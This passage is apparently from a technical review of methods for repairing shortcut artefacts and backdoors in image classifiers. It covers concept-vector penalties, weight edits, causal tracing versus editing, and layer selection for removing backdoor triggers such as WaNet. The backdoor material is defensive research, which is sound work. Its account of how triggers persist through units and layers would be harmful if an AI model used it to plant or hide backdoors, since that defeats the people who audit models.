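Pahde and colleagues tested another penalty, RR-ClArC, which acts on hidden layers by penalising the gradient of the prediction along the artefact's concept vector. After training, TCAV found no consistent effect of the artefact for the skin lesions or the chest X-rays. The penalty trains the network towards nearly this result, because TCAV also uses the gradient along the concept vector. Accuracy also improved on images with the artefact added to every class, which is more independent evidence. A repair needs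 a test of this kind, which changes the image and does not depend on the explanation used in training.

### Why a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair

These methods fail for several reasons, even when the engineer has correctly identified the artefact.

A unit that contributes to a fault can also have legitimate uses. Hakemi and colleagues used their single-weight edit to make a classifier of odd and even numbers forget individual digits, and it worked for every digit except 3. They suspect that the features of a 3 also occur in an 8, so no connection is specific to the 3. Pahde and colleagues note that in medical images, a network may represent the colour patterns of a lesion together with natural variation in skin tone, so suppressing one can damage the other. Better-separated features would help, but sparse autoencoders are unstable, so it is risky to assume that a feature contains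 only one concept.

Many units can also encode the same artefact. Pahde and colleagues compared single neurons with concept vectors as ways to find images containing artefacts such as rulers and pacemakers. The vectors generally did better, even against the best neuron for each artefact. This suggests that the evidence is often spread over several neurons. If so, silencing the neuron whose pictures show the artefact most clearly would leave much of the signal. Retraining can then strengthen the remaining units, as it did with "water" and "bamboo".

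If the network relies on an absence, removing the artefact's signal may leave the fault in place. The skin-lesion network without a penalty almost always classified images without patches as malignant. Setting a patch detector to zero would make every image look patchless to the network, so it would probably classify nearly everything as malignant. Someone who tested the repair only on malignant lesions with patches would think it had worked. Setting a unit to zero cannot teach the network what a benign lesion looks like, so the network has to be retrained.

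Most repairs also need examples or labels of the fault. Concept vectors need images with and without the artefact, weight edits need cleaned copies, and penalties on pixels need masks. NeuronTune doesn't need such labels, but it relies on the network's mistakes, so it needs held-out images in which the shortcut fails. In a dataset where every benign lesion has a patch and no malignant lesion does, the biased network is 99% accurate, so it makes hardly any mistakes to learn from.

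Explanations can reduce the labelling work. Pahde and colleagues rank images by *v* · *h*, have a person check those with the highest scores, and use the corrected labels to compute a better concept vector. This revealed rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. They can also turn a heatmap for the concept vector into a mask, but the masks are not always suitable. For example, the networks responded mainly to the edge of the black circle, and the heatmaps left out most of its area. A person still has to decide whether an unusual feature is an artefact or a rare but valid medical sign.

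Finally, a repair requires choosing which layer to change, and finding where a network represents something does not necessarily show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for language models. It located facts with causal tracing, which disrupts the model's representation of the subject in a prompt and then restores the original activations at one place at a time. If restoring a layer's activations brings back the correct answer, that layer appears to carry the fact. But the size of this effect barely predicted how well an edit to the layer's weights would work, and edits could succeed in layers that tracing had not identified. Tracing tests whether a layer's activations carry the old answer, whereas an edit only has to introduce a new answer that later layers will pass on.

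Yang and colleagues therefore try to estimate the effect of an edit directly. For each layer, they multiply the change in activations between the image with the artefact and its cleaned copy by the average gradient between the two images. They then combine the result with the direction in which the edit would change the weights, and choose the layer with the largest score. In the ISIC experiment, this left a gap of 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 for edits to the last feature layer. In an ImageNet network with a backdoor, edits using one cleaned image reduced the trigger's success rate from 87.2% to 1.6% with the chosen layers and to 3.0% with the last layer. Overall accuracy fell from 69.1% to 66.8% with the chosen layers and to 67.9% with the last layer.

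These results support using attribution to choose a layer. They do not contradict Hase and colleagues, because the score estimates the effect of an edit, not where information is stored. Part of the method's advantage may come from making more than one edit, since it can edit several layers in turn. Yang and colleagues compare layers because, they say, the attributions in every layer add up to the same difference in the output. Conductance has this property, but their formula may not, because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. The formula can give a different result from conductance when an activation changes unevenly between the images.

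The best layer to repair depends on the fault. Ahlers and colleagues tried subtracting the trigger's direction at five depths. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, the repair worked best at the third depth and poorly at the first two. The best depth was different for other attacks, but for each of them it was similar across datasets and networks. Pahde and colleagues found that even within one diagnosis, the layer that best identified images with an artefact was not always the one that best located the artefact.
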